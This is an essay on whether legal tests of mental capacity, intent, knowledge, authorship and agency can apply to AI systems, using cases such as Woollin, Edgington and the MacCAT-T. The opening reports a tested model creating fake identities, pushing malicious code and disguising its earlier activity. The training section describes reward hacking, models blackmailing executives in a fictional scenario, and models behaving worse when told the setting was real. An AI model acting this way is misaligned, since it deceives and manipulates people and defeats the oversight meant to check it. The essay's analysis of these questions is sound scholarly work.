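# Legal tests of mental capacity, intent, authorship, inventorship and agency, and whether they can be applied to AI

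## What a legal test of a mind does

A legal test of a mind is a rule for deciding what someone understood, knew, wanted or thought up. A court or official applies the rule, and the answer has legal consequences. A judge decides whether a patient understood enough to refuse an operation. A jury decides whether a driver meant to hit a cyclist. A patent office may need to know which of two engineers had the idea. Lawyers built these tests around human beings and later extended some of them to companies, which own property and commit crimes without having minds. AI systems now write, negotiate and give advice, and lawyers disagree about whether the tests work on them.

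In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports that the model created several fake identities, tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A jury could easily find that a man who did the same things intended them, but no one can prosecute or sue an AI system.

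### How courts get at a state of mind

Courts cannot observe mental states directly, so they use substitutes, most commonly inference from what people say and do. If a shopper slips a bottle under his coat and walks past the till, magistrates may conclude that he meant to steal it. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the Court of Appeal drew the same kind of inference about company directors who had invited the public to lend them money for altering buildings, buying horses and vans, and developing the supply of fish. The company was deep in debt, and the judges concluded from its finances and the directors' answers in cross-examination that the money was really for paying creditors. Lord Justice Bowen acknowledged that a man's state of mind is very hard to prove, but called it "as much a fact as the state of his digestion".

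Sometimes the legislature decides the question in advance with a presumption. Under section 50 of the *Children and Young Persons Act 1933*, which applies in England and Wales, no child under ten can be guilty of any offence. The presumption is conclusive, so a nine-year-old who plans a theft for a week and boasts about it afterwards cannot be convicted, however strong the evidence that she understood what she was doing.

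Courts also impute states of mind, meaning they treat what one person knows as known to another. Suppose a buyer sends an agent to look over a house, and the agent learns that the cellar floods. In a later dispute with the seller, a court will generally treat the buyer as having known too, whether or not the agent passed the information on. The buyer here is the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts and whom the agent's authorised acts bind. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries of the law American judges often cite, gives the rule in its restatement of agency law, and a federal appeals court has called it axiomatic.

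Finally, a court can disregard the actor's mind and judge the conduct by an outside standard. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Common Law* (1881), imagined a man born "hasty and awkward" who is forever hurting his neighbours by accident. The courts make no allowance for his nature, and he must pay if an ordinarily careful person would have avoided the harm. Holmes gave two reasons. The first is that nobody can measure a man's powers and limits precisely. *Basely v. Clarkson*, an old case he discusses, partly reflects this reason. A man mowing his own land cut some of his neighbour's grass by mistake and lost, and the court remarked that his intention and knowledge could not be known. Holmes preferred the second reason, that people who live together need a certain average of conduct from one another, and an awkward man's slips trouble his neighbours as much as a careless man's.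 That argument does not depend on minds, and it would apply equally to a machine that hurt the neighbours.

Lawyers call a test subjective when it depends on what the particular actor in fact believed, knew or wanted, and objective when it compares outward conduct with a standard, whatever the actor had in mind. The test in *Edgington* was subjective, and the test in the awkward man's case is objective. Imputation doesn't quite fit either category, because one person's actual knowledge may matter but the consequence falls on someone else.

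Gervais and Nay argue from practices like these, in *The Phantom Agent*, that legal intent is a tool for sharing out responsibility and has never been a simple report on inner mental states. This seems right about imputation and much of contract law, but it fits inference much less well. The judges in *Edgington* thought there was a fact about what the directors wanted, and that they had found it. A jury that wrongly infers intent can convict an innocent person. A court may be able to see only conduct and still be trying to find out what the person intended.

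The difference matters a great deal when the actor is a machine. Walking past the till with a hidden bottle is good evidence of intent because people who do that usually intend to steal. Somebody would have to show that the same outward signs go with the same inner states in an AI system. This isn't necessary when the legal test is only about outward conduct.

### Personality, capacity and attribution

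If an elderly woman sells her house to a property company, a court might have to answer three separate questions. The first is whether a company can own a house at all, which is a question of legal personality. The second is whether she understood what she was selling and for how much, which is a question of decision-making capacity. The third is one of attribution: if the company's surveyor knew of a defect in the title, does the law treat the company as knowing it too? Much of the argument about AI comes from confusing these questions.

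Legal personality is the status of being able to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Human beings have it from birth, and companies and states have it too. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, also lists temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Legal systems confer personality, and the river did not have to pass a test of understanding to receive it. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) says there is little doubt that a state could confer some form of personality on AI systems. It also describes as significant the fact that the usual non-human persons, such as religious and governmental bodies, are all groups of human beings.

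Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. An infant can own inherited property but cannot sell it. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, calls the infant a passive legal person, since others must administer her rights and nobody holds her responsible for what she does. An adult of sound mind is an active legal person. Kurki also warns that the phrase "legal capacity" is ambiguous. In the civil-law countries of continental Europe it traditionally means the ability to hold rights, which infants have, but in disability law it often means the power to make one's own decisions, which they lack.

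A rule of attribution treats the act or state of mind of one thing as that of another. A company can know something only if somebody's knowledge counts as the company's. The court has to decide whose act, knowledge or state of mind was meant to count under the particular rule it is applying. *Agents Behaving Badly* (Worthington, 2015) singles out this formula, which is Lord Hoffmann's, as crucial.

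At present, AI usually comes up in court in questions of attribution. The Law Commission imagines a company that has an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that investors sign more readily when it makes false claims about the company's products, so it makes them, and no employee reads the messages. It is an offence to make such statements knowingly or recklessly to attract investors. But the Law Commission explains that the court must decide whether the relevant person knew, regardless of what the AI system "knew", and here no employee did. Recklessness may also be hard to prove, because it requires that the company was aware of a risk of false statements and took it unreasonably. So there may be no offence, even though the statements were false and investors lost money.

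One remedy is to make the AI system a legal person and prosecute it. Another is to change the rules about whose states of mind count. Either can be adopted without the other. Gervais and Nay want attribution without personality, so that a machine's conduct can have legal consequences for the people behind it even though the machine has no rights or duties.

### What the tests are for

Mental tests do several jobs, and a test that is good at one may be useless for another.

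One job of these tests is to decide when a transaction binds. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American case of 1954, a man signed a paper selling his farm and later said that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. The Federal Court of Australia's *Three Issues in Construction of Contracts* quotes Holmes's earlier statement of the principle, that a contract needs "the agreement of two sets of external signs" and the parties need not have meant the same thing. The principle is meant to let people rely on what others say to them. Capacity rules also help decide when a transaction binds, but they protect people who cannot understand what they are agreeing to.

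Criminal courts use mental tests to grade blame. A death can be a murder, a lesser crime or an accident, depending on the mental element, the state of mind a rule requires in addition to the act. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft, has four levels: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Because a conviction can lead to prison, it matters whether the accused really had the required state of mind. *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a contract case that judged intent by outward words and conduct, would therefore be a poor model.

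A third use is to allocate risk, above all in the law of accidents. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody can find out whether it mistook the child for rubbish or worked out that the house would stay cleaner without the child. In an ordinary negligence claim, the robot's reasons, if it had any, would hardly matter. The court would ask whether that sort of harm was foreseeable to the makers and sellers, and whether they took reasonable care. If they took reasonable care, they might well escape liability.

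The last function is to reward creation. Copyright starts with an author and a patent with an inventor, and both give the owner a right to stop others from copying or using the work. In US patent law, the inventor is the person who forms a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention, a mental event that lawyers call conception. The usual justification for these rights is that the prospect of reward encourages people to create, which fits less easily with a machine that would have produced the same thing without a reward.

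### Models, agents and what training rewards

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using an enormous mathematical function with adjustable settings. Developers first adjust the settings until the function is good at predicting what comes next in human writing. The Law Commission notes that a person reading day and night would need thousands of years to read a leading model's training text. In further training, the model answers questions or attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the results, and the developers adjust the settings to make high-scoring outputs more likely. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around such a model, that uses tools such as a web browser to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. If told to arrange a holiday, it might choose a place, compare prices, book the flights and negotiate over the room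 with the hotel's own AI agent.

The word "agent" has several meanings here. In agency law, an agent is someone who acts for a principal and can bind the principal. American statutes also use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts in a transaction without human review. An AI agent that books a hotel room may well be an electronic agent, but the engineering term does not make it an agent under agency law.

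Training matters for legal tests mainly because it scores a model's outputs. If sounding sorry earns a higher score, training will produce a model that sounds sorry, whether or not it is sorry. Engineers call it reward hacking when a system scores well in a way its developers did not intend. Courts face a similar problem, gaming, in which the subject of a test produces the evidence the test relies on without having the property it is meant to detect, or hides a property it does have. The Law Commission describes an experiment in which a leading developer gave 16 models access to e-mail in a fictional company. Some of them blackmailed executives, and some behaved worse when told that the setting was real. An examiner who observes such a system only in settings it treats as tests may judge it too favourably.

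Some of what a model learns may be real ability rather than pretence. The surest way to get sums right is to learn arithmetic, and a model trained to get sums right may do that. Gervais and Nay point to research on neural networks, the kind of program that includes language models, in which a network first memorised its training examples and then, after thousands of further training steps, learned the general method. A model could score well either way, so an examiner cannot tell from the score alone whether it has memorised answers or learned the method.

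### Three questions to ask of each test

Whether an AI could pass a legal test depends on what the test requires. If a statute requires a natural person, meaning a human being, no AI can pass, however much software improves. If it requires only certain outward behaviour, some systems may pass already. Whether an AI could pass a test that requires understanding is disputed. The Law Commission wrote in 2025 that AI models have no model of the world by which they understand it. Gervais and Nay cite experiments that found internal representations of space and time in language models, and add that philosophers may argue about whether this is understanding but courts need not. But courts may have to decide that question, at least for tests that exist to protect people who do not understand.

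A legal test of a mental capacity may not distinguish having the capacity from imitating it. Judges usually don't need to worry much about this with people, since few of us can keep up a convincing show of understanding a mortgage without understanding it. A language model might be able to, because it has read a vast number of descriptions of how people who understand things talk. The distinction doesn't matter where the test is purely objective, because such a test requires only careful behaviour.

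Even if an AI system passed a legal test, the legal consequence could be pointless or harmful. Damages mean little to a defendant that owns nothing, and the Law Commission observes that an AI system would need to hold funds before anyone could meaningfully hold it to account. It also observes that giving an AI system legal personality might shield its developers from claims.

Writers on the subject have given very different answers, and several of them lean on the corporation as a precedent. The main views are these:

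- Only a human being can be an author, so what a machine makes on its own has no copyright.
- Only a human being can be an inventor, however good the machine's idea.
- A machine's acts belong to whoever uses it, as they already do when software concludes a contract.
- Courts should judge AI by outside standards and stop looking for a mind; Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay quote, compare AI programs to agents that have no intentions but create risks.
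- Intent is a pattern of goal-directed behaviour, and experimenters can test a machine for it without any claim about consciousness. This is functional intent.
- An AI with the right capacities should hold rights and duties of its own. *Formalizing rights and duties for legal personhood* proposes, for rights, to ask whether the system can understand a right and can exercise it by its own choice.

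## Tests of whether a person can decide, and what happens when an AI takes them

Anyone who wants to give AI systems rights according to their capacities needs a way to measure those capacities. The obvious place to look is the law on people who may be too ill or confused to decide for themselves. In England and Wales that law is the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers decisions as different as refusing an operation and selling a house.

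The Act requires doctors, carers and judges to presume that a person has capacity until somebody shows, on the balance of probabilities, that he lacks it. They must take all practicable steps to help him decide before treating him as unable to, and they may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision. For example, a pensioner's decision to put his savings into his nephew's failing restaurant does not by itself show that he can't manage money.

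To rebut the presumption, someone must show that the person cannot make the particular decision at the time he has to make it. Under section 3, this means that he cannot do at least one of the following:

- understand the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision, by speech, sign language or any other means

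These tests are not very demanding. A person can meet them by understanding an explanation in simple language or pictures and remembering it for a short time.

The inability must also come from an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it functions. The explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* call this the "diagnostic test" and give psychiatric illness, dementia, brain damage and toxic confusion as examples. So a healthy man who cannot understand his mortgage because he is bad with numbers doesn't lack capacity under the Act.

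### The four abilities and the MacCAT-T

American doctors mostly use a different list, which Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso published in 1988. A patient must be able to express a choice, understand the facts, appreciate that they apply to him, and reason about them. *The Statutory Codification of Decisional Capacity Standards* (Appel, 2023) reports that 41 states and the District of Columbia define medical decision-making capacity by statute. Only ten of these jurisdictions include at least three of the four abilities in their definitions, so in much of the country the full list is clinical practice rather than law.

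Appreciation is the hardest ability to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes an elderly woman with gangrene whose surgeons wanted to amputate her feet. She could repeat what they had told her, but she also talked about what she would do once her feet had healed, so she evidently didn't believe it. Some theorists think a patient should also be able to imagine what each outcome would feel like. Psychologists have found that most people are very bad at this, so a test that required it would disqualify a large part of the population. A fair number of patients fail even the weaker requirement. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes a 1995 study of 92 people hospitalized with major depression. Twenty-two fell short on at least one ability, and half of those fell short on appreciation.

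The most common way to assess the four abilities is an interview called the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T. In *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients* (Cairns, Maddock and colleagues, 2005), it took about 20 minutes on psychiatric wards in London. The interviewer explains the patient's illness, the treatment his doctors recommend, and its benefits and risks, and checks what he has understood. She then asks whether he thinks this applies to him, gets him to compare the treatment with an alternative, and asks which he wants. Each answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points, and the maximum scores are 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice.

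MacCAT-T scores alone do not determine whether a person has capacity. The test has no pass mark, as *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) explains, so some researchers set their own and others combine the scores with a clinical interview. The choice can greatly change how many people are found to lack capacity. In one sample of 215 psychiatric inpatients, 4 (1.86%) lacked capacity under a rule that counted only the very lowest scores, and 75 (34.9%) lacked it under the Irish legal criteria.

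### Wills, contracts, trials and witnesses

Courts defined capacity for wills, testimony and contracts long before anyone defined it for medical decisions. The leading English case on wills is *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870). John Banks believed that evil spirits and a dead man were pursuing him, but the court upheld his will in favour of his niece because the delusions had not affected it. Someone making a will must understand what a will does, roughly what he owns, and who might reasonably expect something from him. He must also be free of any mental disorder that distorts his affections and leads him to make gifts he would not otherwise have made.

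For contracts, American courts often look to section 15 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, another of the American Law Institute's summaries. Under it, a person with a mental illness or defect may cancel a contract if he could not reasonably understand its nature and consequences. He may also cancel if he understood the contract but could not act reasonably, provided the other side had reason to know of his condition. This second rule might cover a woman who buys four cars in one afternoon during a manic episode, if the dealer could see that something was wrong.

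A criminal defendant must be fit for trial. In *Dusky v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1960) held that he must be able to consult his lawyer "with a reasonable degree of rational understanding" and must understand the proceedings against him rationally as well as factually. Knowing where he is and remembering some of what happened is not enough. A man who can name the judge and the charge, but is convinced that his own lawyer works for the devil, has a factual understanding but probably not a rational one.

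The test for witnesses is the least demanding. In criminal trials in England and Wales, people of any age can give evidence if they can understand the questions and give answers that others can understand, so a four-year-old may well pass.

### How far assessors agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between assessors with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when assessors agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Cairns and colleagues had two interviewers see the same 55 patients between one and seven days apart. The interviewers reached the same conclusion about capacity in 91% of cases, with a kappa of 0.82. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, three psychiatrists scored 39 inpatients and agreed almost perfectly on all four abilities.

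Assessors agree much less often when the cases are hard. In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), five experienced doctors watched videotaped interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 people with mild Alzheimer's. They agreed 98% of the time about the healthy group but only 56% of the time about the patients, which was not much better than chance (kappa 0.14). The Jury Expert's *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2013) describes a field study of fitness for trial, in which three evaluators saw the defendant in most of the 241 cases. They were unanimous 71% of the time. Three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time. Doctors also miss many patients who lack capacity. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* (Barstow, Shahan and Roberts, 2018) cites an analysis of eight studies in which physicians identified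 only 42% of the patients whom a formal evaluation found incapable.

Cairns and colleagues also looked at why assessors disagree. Four senior clinicians read transcripts of the interviews, and their agreement with the interviewer averaged a kappa of 0.60. For a second set of transcripts, they also had a summary of each patient's history, about 200 words long, and the average kappa was 0.84. Assessors seem to need much information that is not in the patient's answers. Some clinicians treated a few sensible answers as sufficient evidence of reasoning, while others thought that any real inconsistency was disqualifying. Assessors were probably also biased towards finding capacity in patients who made the "correct" decision and agreed to treatment. A language model is trained extensively to give answers that people approve of, and its assessor would have no case history to check them against.

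### An AI agent and a flour contract

Nobody appears to have published the results of giving the MacCAT-T, or any similar instrument, to a language model. The best alternative is to work through an example using what researchers have found about models in other settings.

Suppose a company with three bakeries uses an AI agent to do its purchasing. A mill offers a two-year contract at a fixed price for at least five tonnes of flour a month, with a £20,000 charge for leaving early. The bakeries use six tonnes a month for most of the year but only four in July and August. The owner has told the agent to approve the contract if it suits the business.

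The agent's answers would almost certainly meet the test for understanding. It could explain the minimum order and the exit charge in plain English, and would probably point out that the company would be paying for an unwanted tonne in each summer month. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) offers some support. It tested 15 models on 400 scenarios about human rights in people's lives, and seven scored above 4 out of 5 for comprehension. The best, GPT-6.1-sol, scored 4.41. The MacCAT-T would not settle the dispute over whether such a model understands anything in a deeper sense. Communicating the decision is easier still, since the agent only has to write "approved".

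Whether the agent can use or weigh the information is less clear. All 15 models in *HEARSAYBENCH* did worse at working out what a situation permits than at comprehending it, with an average drop of 24%. But the drop was 28 to 37% for the four weakest models and only 5% for GPT-6.1-sol, so the problem may shrink as models improve. The scenarios were also about human rights rather than contracts, and an agent that is good at arithmetic might do better with a contract for flour. Section 3 also requires the person to use the information in making the decision, which is harder to show. The agent can list advantages and drawbacks, but the list doesn't prove that they led to its decision.

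Whether the agent can retain the relevant information depends on how long the decision takes. In a single session, the whole contract is part of the text the model is processing, and it can quote clause 14 whenever asked. That should be enough for a decision made in one sitting, because the Act accepts retention for a short period. If the negotiations last three weeks and the agent starts a new session every morning, it will have only what its software saved from the day before. Its retention is then doubtful, but it may still pass the test. A person with a poor memory can rely on a notebook, and the agent's saved notes seem much the same if they are accurate.

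Making a stable choice is harder for an AI agent. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same agent might approve the same contract on eight runs and reject it on two. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human experts on decisions about support for people with these disorders. As the title indicates, both were inconsistent. The models also rated their own intellectual humility much higher than the experts rated theirs, but the models' ratings were unrelated to their consistency. This is weak evidence about flour contracts, but it suggests that an assessor should not rely on a model's modest tone.

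People waver too. When a patient says yes on Monday and no on Tuesday, the assessor knows she is dealing with one person who can't make up his mind. When ten runs of a model give different answers, it isn't obvious whether they come from one indecisive agent or ten decisive ones. *Mens ReAI?*, a blog post on whether an AI could sue in court, raises the related difficulty that each instance of a model is separate from the others, and that the persona it adopts can drift even within one conversation.

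The test fails most clearly on appreciation. Barstow and colleagues suggest asking a patient, "What do you think will actually happen to you if you accept this treatment?" The agent's accurate answer would be "nothing", because the company pays for the flour and the agent has no money to lose. The woman with gangrene failed because she had a false belief about what would happen to her, but there is no such fact for the agent to get right or wrong.

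A human purchasing manager is in a similar position, since it isn't her flour either. She doesn't have to prove that she appreciates the consequences for herself before she signs, and the common law has traditionally allowed even a child to make a contract on an adult's behalf. The contract binds the adult, so the adult's capacity is what matters. In the flour example, that would be the capacity of the bakeries' owner.

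The older tests give equally mixed results. A language model could easily meet the English standard for witnesses if it only had to understand questions and give intelligible answers, though no court could punish it for lying. *Mens ReAI?* casts doubt on whether a chatbot would be a competent witness, partly because one insisted in late 2025 that the playwright Tom Stoppard was alive a week after his death. This is a weak argument, because competent witnesses can also be unaware of recent news, and courts generally leave mistakes to cross-examination. The post raises a better question under *Dusky*, which is whether something without coherent beliefs or a unified identity can have a rational understanding of anything. But no AI currently faces proceedings that it would need to understand. An AI also cannot make a will, because it owns no property.

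### Why the presumption does not carry over

If the agent misread "five tonnes" as "five bags" and approved the contract, the mistake would not show a lack of capacity under the 2005 Act. The Act requires the inability to decide to result from an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in its functioning. An AI has no brain, and whether it has a mind is disputed. Anyone who called a corrupted file or a botched update a disturbance in the functioning of the mind would first have to establish that the system had a mind, and the Act contains no test for that. An AI therefore cannot fail the Act's test, but that is a poor reason to conclude that it has capacity.

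The trouble is that Parliament designed its test for a class of beings who can generally make decisions. It presumed that each of them could and gave the courts a way to identify the exceptions, not a way to determine which kinds of things can make decisions. Similarly, Appel points out that Appelbaum and Grisso designed the four abilities for patients who had lost capacity through illness. Doctors have since applied them to people who have never accepted scientific medicine, and Appel regards this as a problem even though these patients are human.

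The standards for mental capacity are low because most adults have to be able to meet them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an account of capacity that did not count most ordinary adults as capable most of the time would interfere intolerably with their freedom to run their own lives. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, most of the healthy comparison subjects got perfect scores, while 84% or 62% of the people with Alzheimer's, depending on the threshold, fell short on at least one ability. Such a test is useful for detecting damage. A language model with a perfect score would match most of the healthy subjects, but their scores were not why anyone believed they had capacity.

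The probability that a finding of incapacity is correct depends on how common incapacity is among people like the one tested. Barstow and colleagues report that 2.8% of healthy older adults lack capacity, against 54% of people with Alzheimer's. For the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, another common interview, they report a likelihood ratio of 8.5, meaning that a finding of incapacity is 8.5 times as likely for someone who lacks capacity as for someone who has it. Multiplying the odds of incapacity before the interview by 8.5 gives the odds after such a finding. For a healthy older adult, the odds rise from about 0.029 to 0.245, a probability of about 20%, so the finding is probably a false alarm. For a person with Alzheimer's, they rise from about 1.2 to 10, a probability of about 91%.

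An assessor can do this calculation for people because researchers have studied many of them. Nobody knows what the starting odds should be for a language model, or whether the ratio of 8.5 would hold for a system whose training text may well have included the interview questions.

Children are an awkward case for the claim that capacity tests only pick out exceptions. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), the House of Lords held that a girl under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to fully understand what is proposed. The law does not presume that she has this ability, so she gains the power to decide by showing it. The doctor who assesses her was once a child too and has a good idea of what a sensible answer from a 15-year-old indicates. The doctor also knows that the girl will have to live with the result.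 A similar test for AI systems is possible in principle, but someone would have to show that its questions measured the same thing in a machine as in a 15-year-old girl.

A finding that the agent lacks capacity would also seem to do little good. When a person lacks capacity under the Act, others must decide for him in his best interests, and it is not clear that a purchasing agent has any interests. Under section 15 of the *Restatement*, a person who lacked capacity when making a contract may be able to get out of it. The rule is meant to protect vulnerable people from bad bargains, but applying it to the bakeries would let a business escape the consequences of its choice of software. The company could wait until the price of flour fell and then argue that its agent had lacked capacity when it made the contract. Mills would soon stop dealing with AI agents.

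The 2005 Act does specify who may decide on someone else's behalf. A person can grant a lasting power of attorney, which allows someone else to manage the person's affairs after they lose capacity. Under section 10, the attorney must be an individual aged 18 or over or, if the power covers only property and financial affairs, a trust corporation, a type of company that can act as a trustee. An AI system is neither, so it cannot hold the power even if it would do well in an interview, which a trust corporation does not need to take.

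## How law tests for intent and knowledge in people

A person with full capacity can still injure someone by accident, so criminal courts need other tests for what a defendant wanted and knew. In most American states, these tests come from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* or are strongly influenced by it. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) uses a story to show how the Code's four levels of culpability differ. A man named John is carrying wooden planks, some end up on a bike trail, and two cyclists crash.

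- John acts purposely if hurting cyclists is his conscious object. Perhaps they are noisy and he wants them to fall.
- He acts knowingly if he has some other aim, such as getting rid of a heavy load, but is practically certain that cyclists will get hurt.
- He acts recklessly if he is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of a crash and leaves the planks there anyway, because he is keen to start his carpentry.
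- He acts negligently if the risk never crosses his mind but should have.

The ABA Journal article *Jurors Confuse Knowing and Reckless Conduct, Study Finds* describes a blameless version, in which a sudden strong wind makes John drop the planks despite his best efforts to hold on.

The planks and the crash are the same in all four cases. Purpose differs from knowledge in what John wants, and knowledge differs from recklessness in how likely he thinks the crash is. John has thought about the risk if he is reckless, but not if he is negligent. Negligence is therefore an objective test, while the other three levels depend on what was actually in his mind. Recklessness also has an objective part, since ignoring the risk must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.

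If a cyclist died, the level could greatly affect the sentence. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) notes that in many states a purposeful or knowing killing can bring decades in prison, while a reckless or negligent one may bring as little as probation. The levels apply to facts as well as results. A man who moves hazardous waste without a permit is generally not guilty unless he knew that the waste was hazardous, even if he was careless about finding out.

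### Indirect intent

English murder law has no separate category for knowing killings. It requires intent to kill or to cause really serious injury, so judges have had to decide when a result the defendant did not want counts as intended. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the boy died of a fractured skull. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious harm. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intent if he had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder.

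The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reduced the conviction to manslaughter because awareness of a substantial risk is only recklessness. When a defendant did not want the result, a jury may find intent only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and he realised that it was. This threshold is so high that Lord Steyn accepted it might not cover a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team.

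The law is not entirely clear on whether foreseeing a virtual certainty is a kind of intent or only strong evidence of it. Lord Steyn read the earlier case he was following in the first way, but juries are allowed, not required, to find intent on this basis. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated the rule as one of evidence, but added that the two views differed very little. The difference might matter a lot for an AI system. A system that correctly predicts a harmful side effect and carries on would have intent on the first view, while on the second a court would still have to ask whether the prediction was evidence of anything further.

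English judges have also tried to determine intent without relying on the defendant's actual state of mind. In *DPP v Smith*, a driver trying to avoid arrest killed a policeman who was clinging to his car. The House of Lords treated him as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen. Critics attacked the decision severely, and Parliament reversed its effect in 1967. This is awkward for Gervais and Nay's theory that legal intent never described inner states, since Parliament seems to have wanted juries to decide what was actually in a defendant's mind before convicting him of murder.

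Tort law, which covers claims for compensation, has a similar rule. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), Brian Dailey, aged five years and nine months, moved a lawn chair just before Ruth Garratt tried to sit in it. She fell and broke her hip. The trial judge found that Brian had not meant to hurt her or play a prank, and dismissed her claim. The Supreme Court of Washington sent the case back, because Brian would still have had the necessary intent if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. Realising there was a grave risk would not have been enough. The trial judge then found that he had known, and she won. An English criminal court would have treated Brian as too young to be guilty, but his age did not protect him here because compensation does not require the same kind of blame.

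### Wilful blindness

A defendant who suspects the truth may deliberately avoid confirming it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Hong Kong company Pentalpha wanted to make a deep fryer for an American customer. In Hong Kong, it bought a fryer made by the French company SEB, which carried no American patent markings there, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that the design was a copy, and he failed to find SEB's patent.

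In Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB, SEB had to show that Pentalpha knew its customer's sales would infringe a patent. The U.S. Supreme Court held that wilful blindness was enough. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A reckless defendant is aware of a substantial risk but need not have done anything to stay ignorant. Pentalpha had copied SEB's fryer and did not tell this to the lawyer it hired to check for patents. The Court could think of no reason for withholding this except to be able to deny knowledge later.

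Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge because someone can think that a fact is highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also thought the doctrine was unnecessary, because efforts to avoid evidence often show that a person already knows. The *Model Penal Code* addresses his first objection by counting awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist.

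### How prosecutors prove intent

Defendants rarely admit to a guilty state of mind, so prosecutors try to prove it by ruling out innocent explanations. Suppose John says he dropped the planks by accident. If he looked up the cycling club's timetable the day before and chose a blind bend, the jury can probably rule out both an accident and a sudden impulse. Evidence of planning does not always show what the goal was, though, because John might have been planning to build a ramp.

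Persistence is better evidence that John wanted a crash. He might put the planks back after a walker clears them away, or lay planks on the club's new route after it changes course. A man who merely tolerated a crash as a side effect of dumping wood would have no reason to try again when nobody crashed. Persistence can therefore distinguish purpose from knowledge, which planning alone often cannot do.

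Concealment is mainly evidence of knowledge. If John covers the planks with leaves beforehand, he presumably knows that cyclists would avoid them if they could see them. Concealment afterwards is weaker evidence, because a man who was only careless might also panic and lie to the police.

A motive, such as a long quarrel with the club, rebuts the defence that John had no reason to hurt anyone, but many people have quarrels and never act on them. Statements can be the most direct evidence. If John wrote to a friend that "they'll be on the ground by noon", it is hard for him to claim that he never thought about the cyclists, unless he was joking. His later denials are weaker evidence because he has an obvious reason to lie.

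Prosecutors use the same methods against businesses. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* compares the cases of Backpage, a website that ran advertisements for prostitution, and FedEx, which shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies. According to prosecutors, Backpage's staff edited advertisements to remove explicit offers and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. This is hard to explain as indifference to what customers were doing, and prosecutors won convictions against several executives. FedEx had received repeated warnings about the pharmacies but treated them like any other customer. The government dropped its case four days into the trial. The judge had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended their illegal distribution.

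### How well jurors apply the levels

Shen and colleagues ran their experiments online with 1,326 American adults. They wrote 30 basic stories, including the one about the planks, and made five versions of each, one for each level and one in which John was blameless. Each version had three sentences, and the second conveyed John's state of mind. In the main sorting experiment, 201 people read 30 stories each and matched them to the legal definitions. They correctly matched 78% of the purposeful stories and 88% of the blameless ones, but only 50% of the knowing, 48% of the negligent and 40% of the reckless ones. Guessing would have been right about 20% of the time. Nine professors of criminal law were right 84% of the time overall.

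Another 196 people chose punishments on a scale from 0 to 9 without seeing the definitions. Their average punishments for knowing and reckless conduct differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those six they punished the reckless John more. Giving people the definitions did not solve the problem. Shen and colleagues suggest this may be because knowledge and recklessness differ only in the degree of risk, while the other boundaries depend on whether John wanted the result or was aware of the risk at all.

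*The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014), by largely the same team, repeated and extended the work with more than 1,600 new subjects. Better wording helped people recognise recklessness, but knowing and reckless conduct remained by far the hardest to identify, and people still punished them alike. So bad wording was part of the problem, but many people also seem to see no moral difference between the two, and may even stretch the idea of intent to cover both. The paper describes a 2012 study about an employer whose workman gets an electric shock. Among subjects who read the reckless version, 35% said the employer had acted intentionally, even when he had put the chance of injury at 3%.

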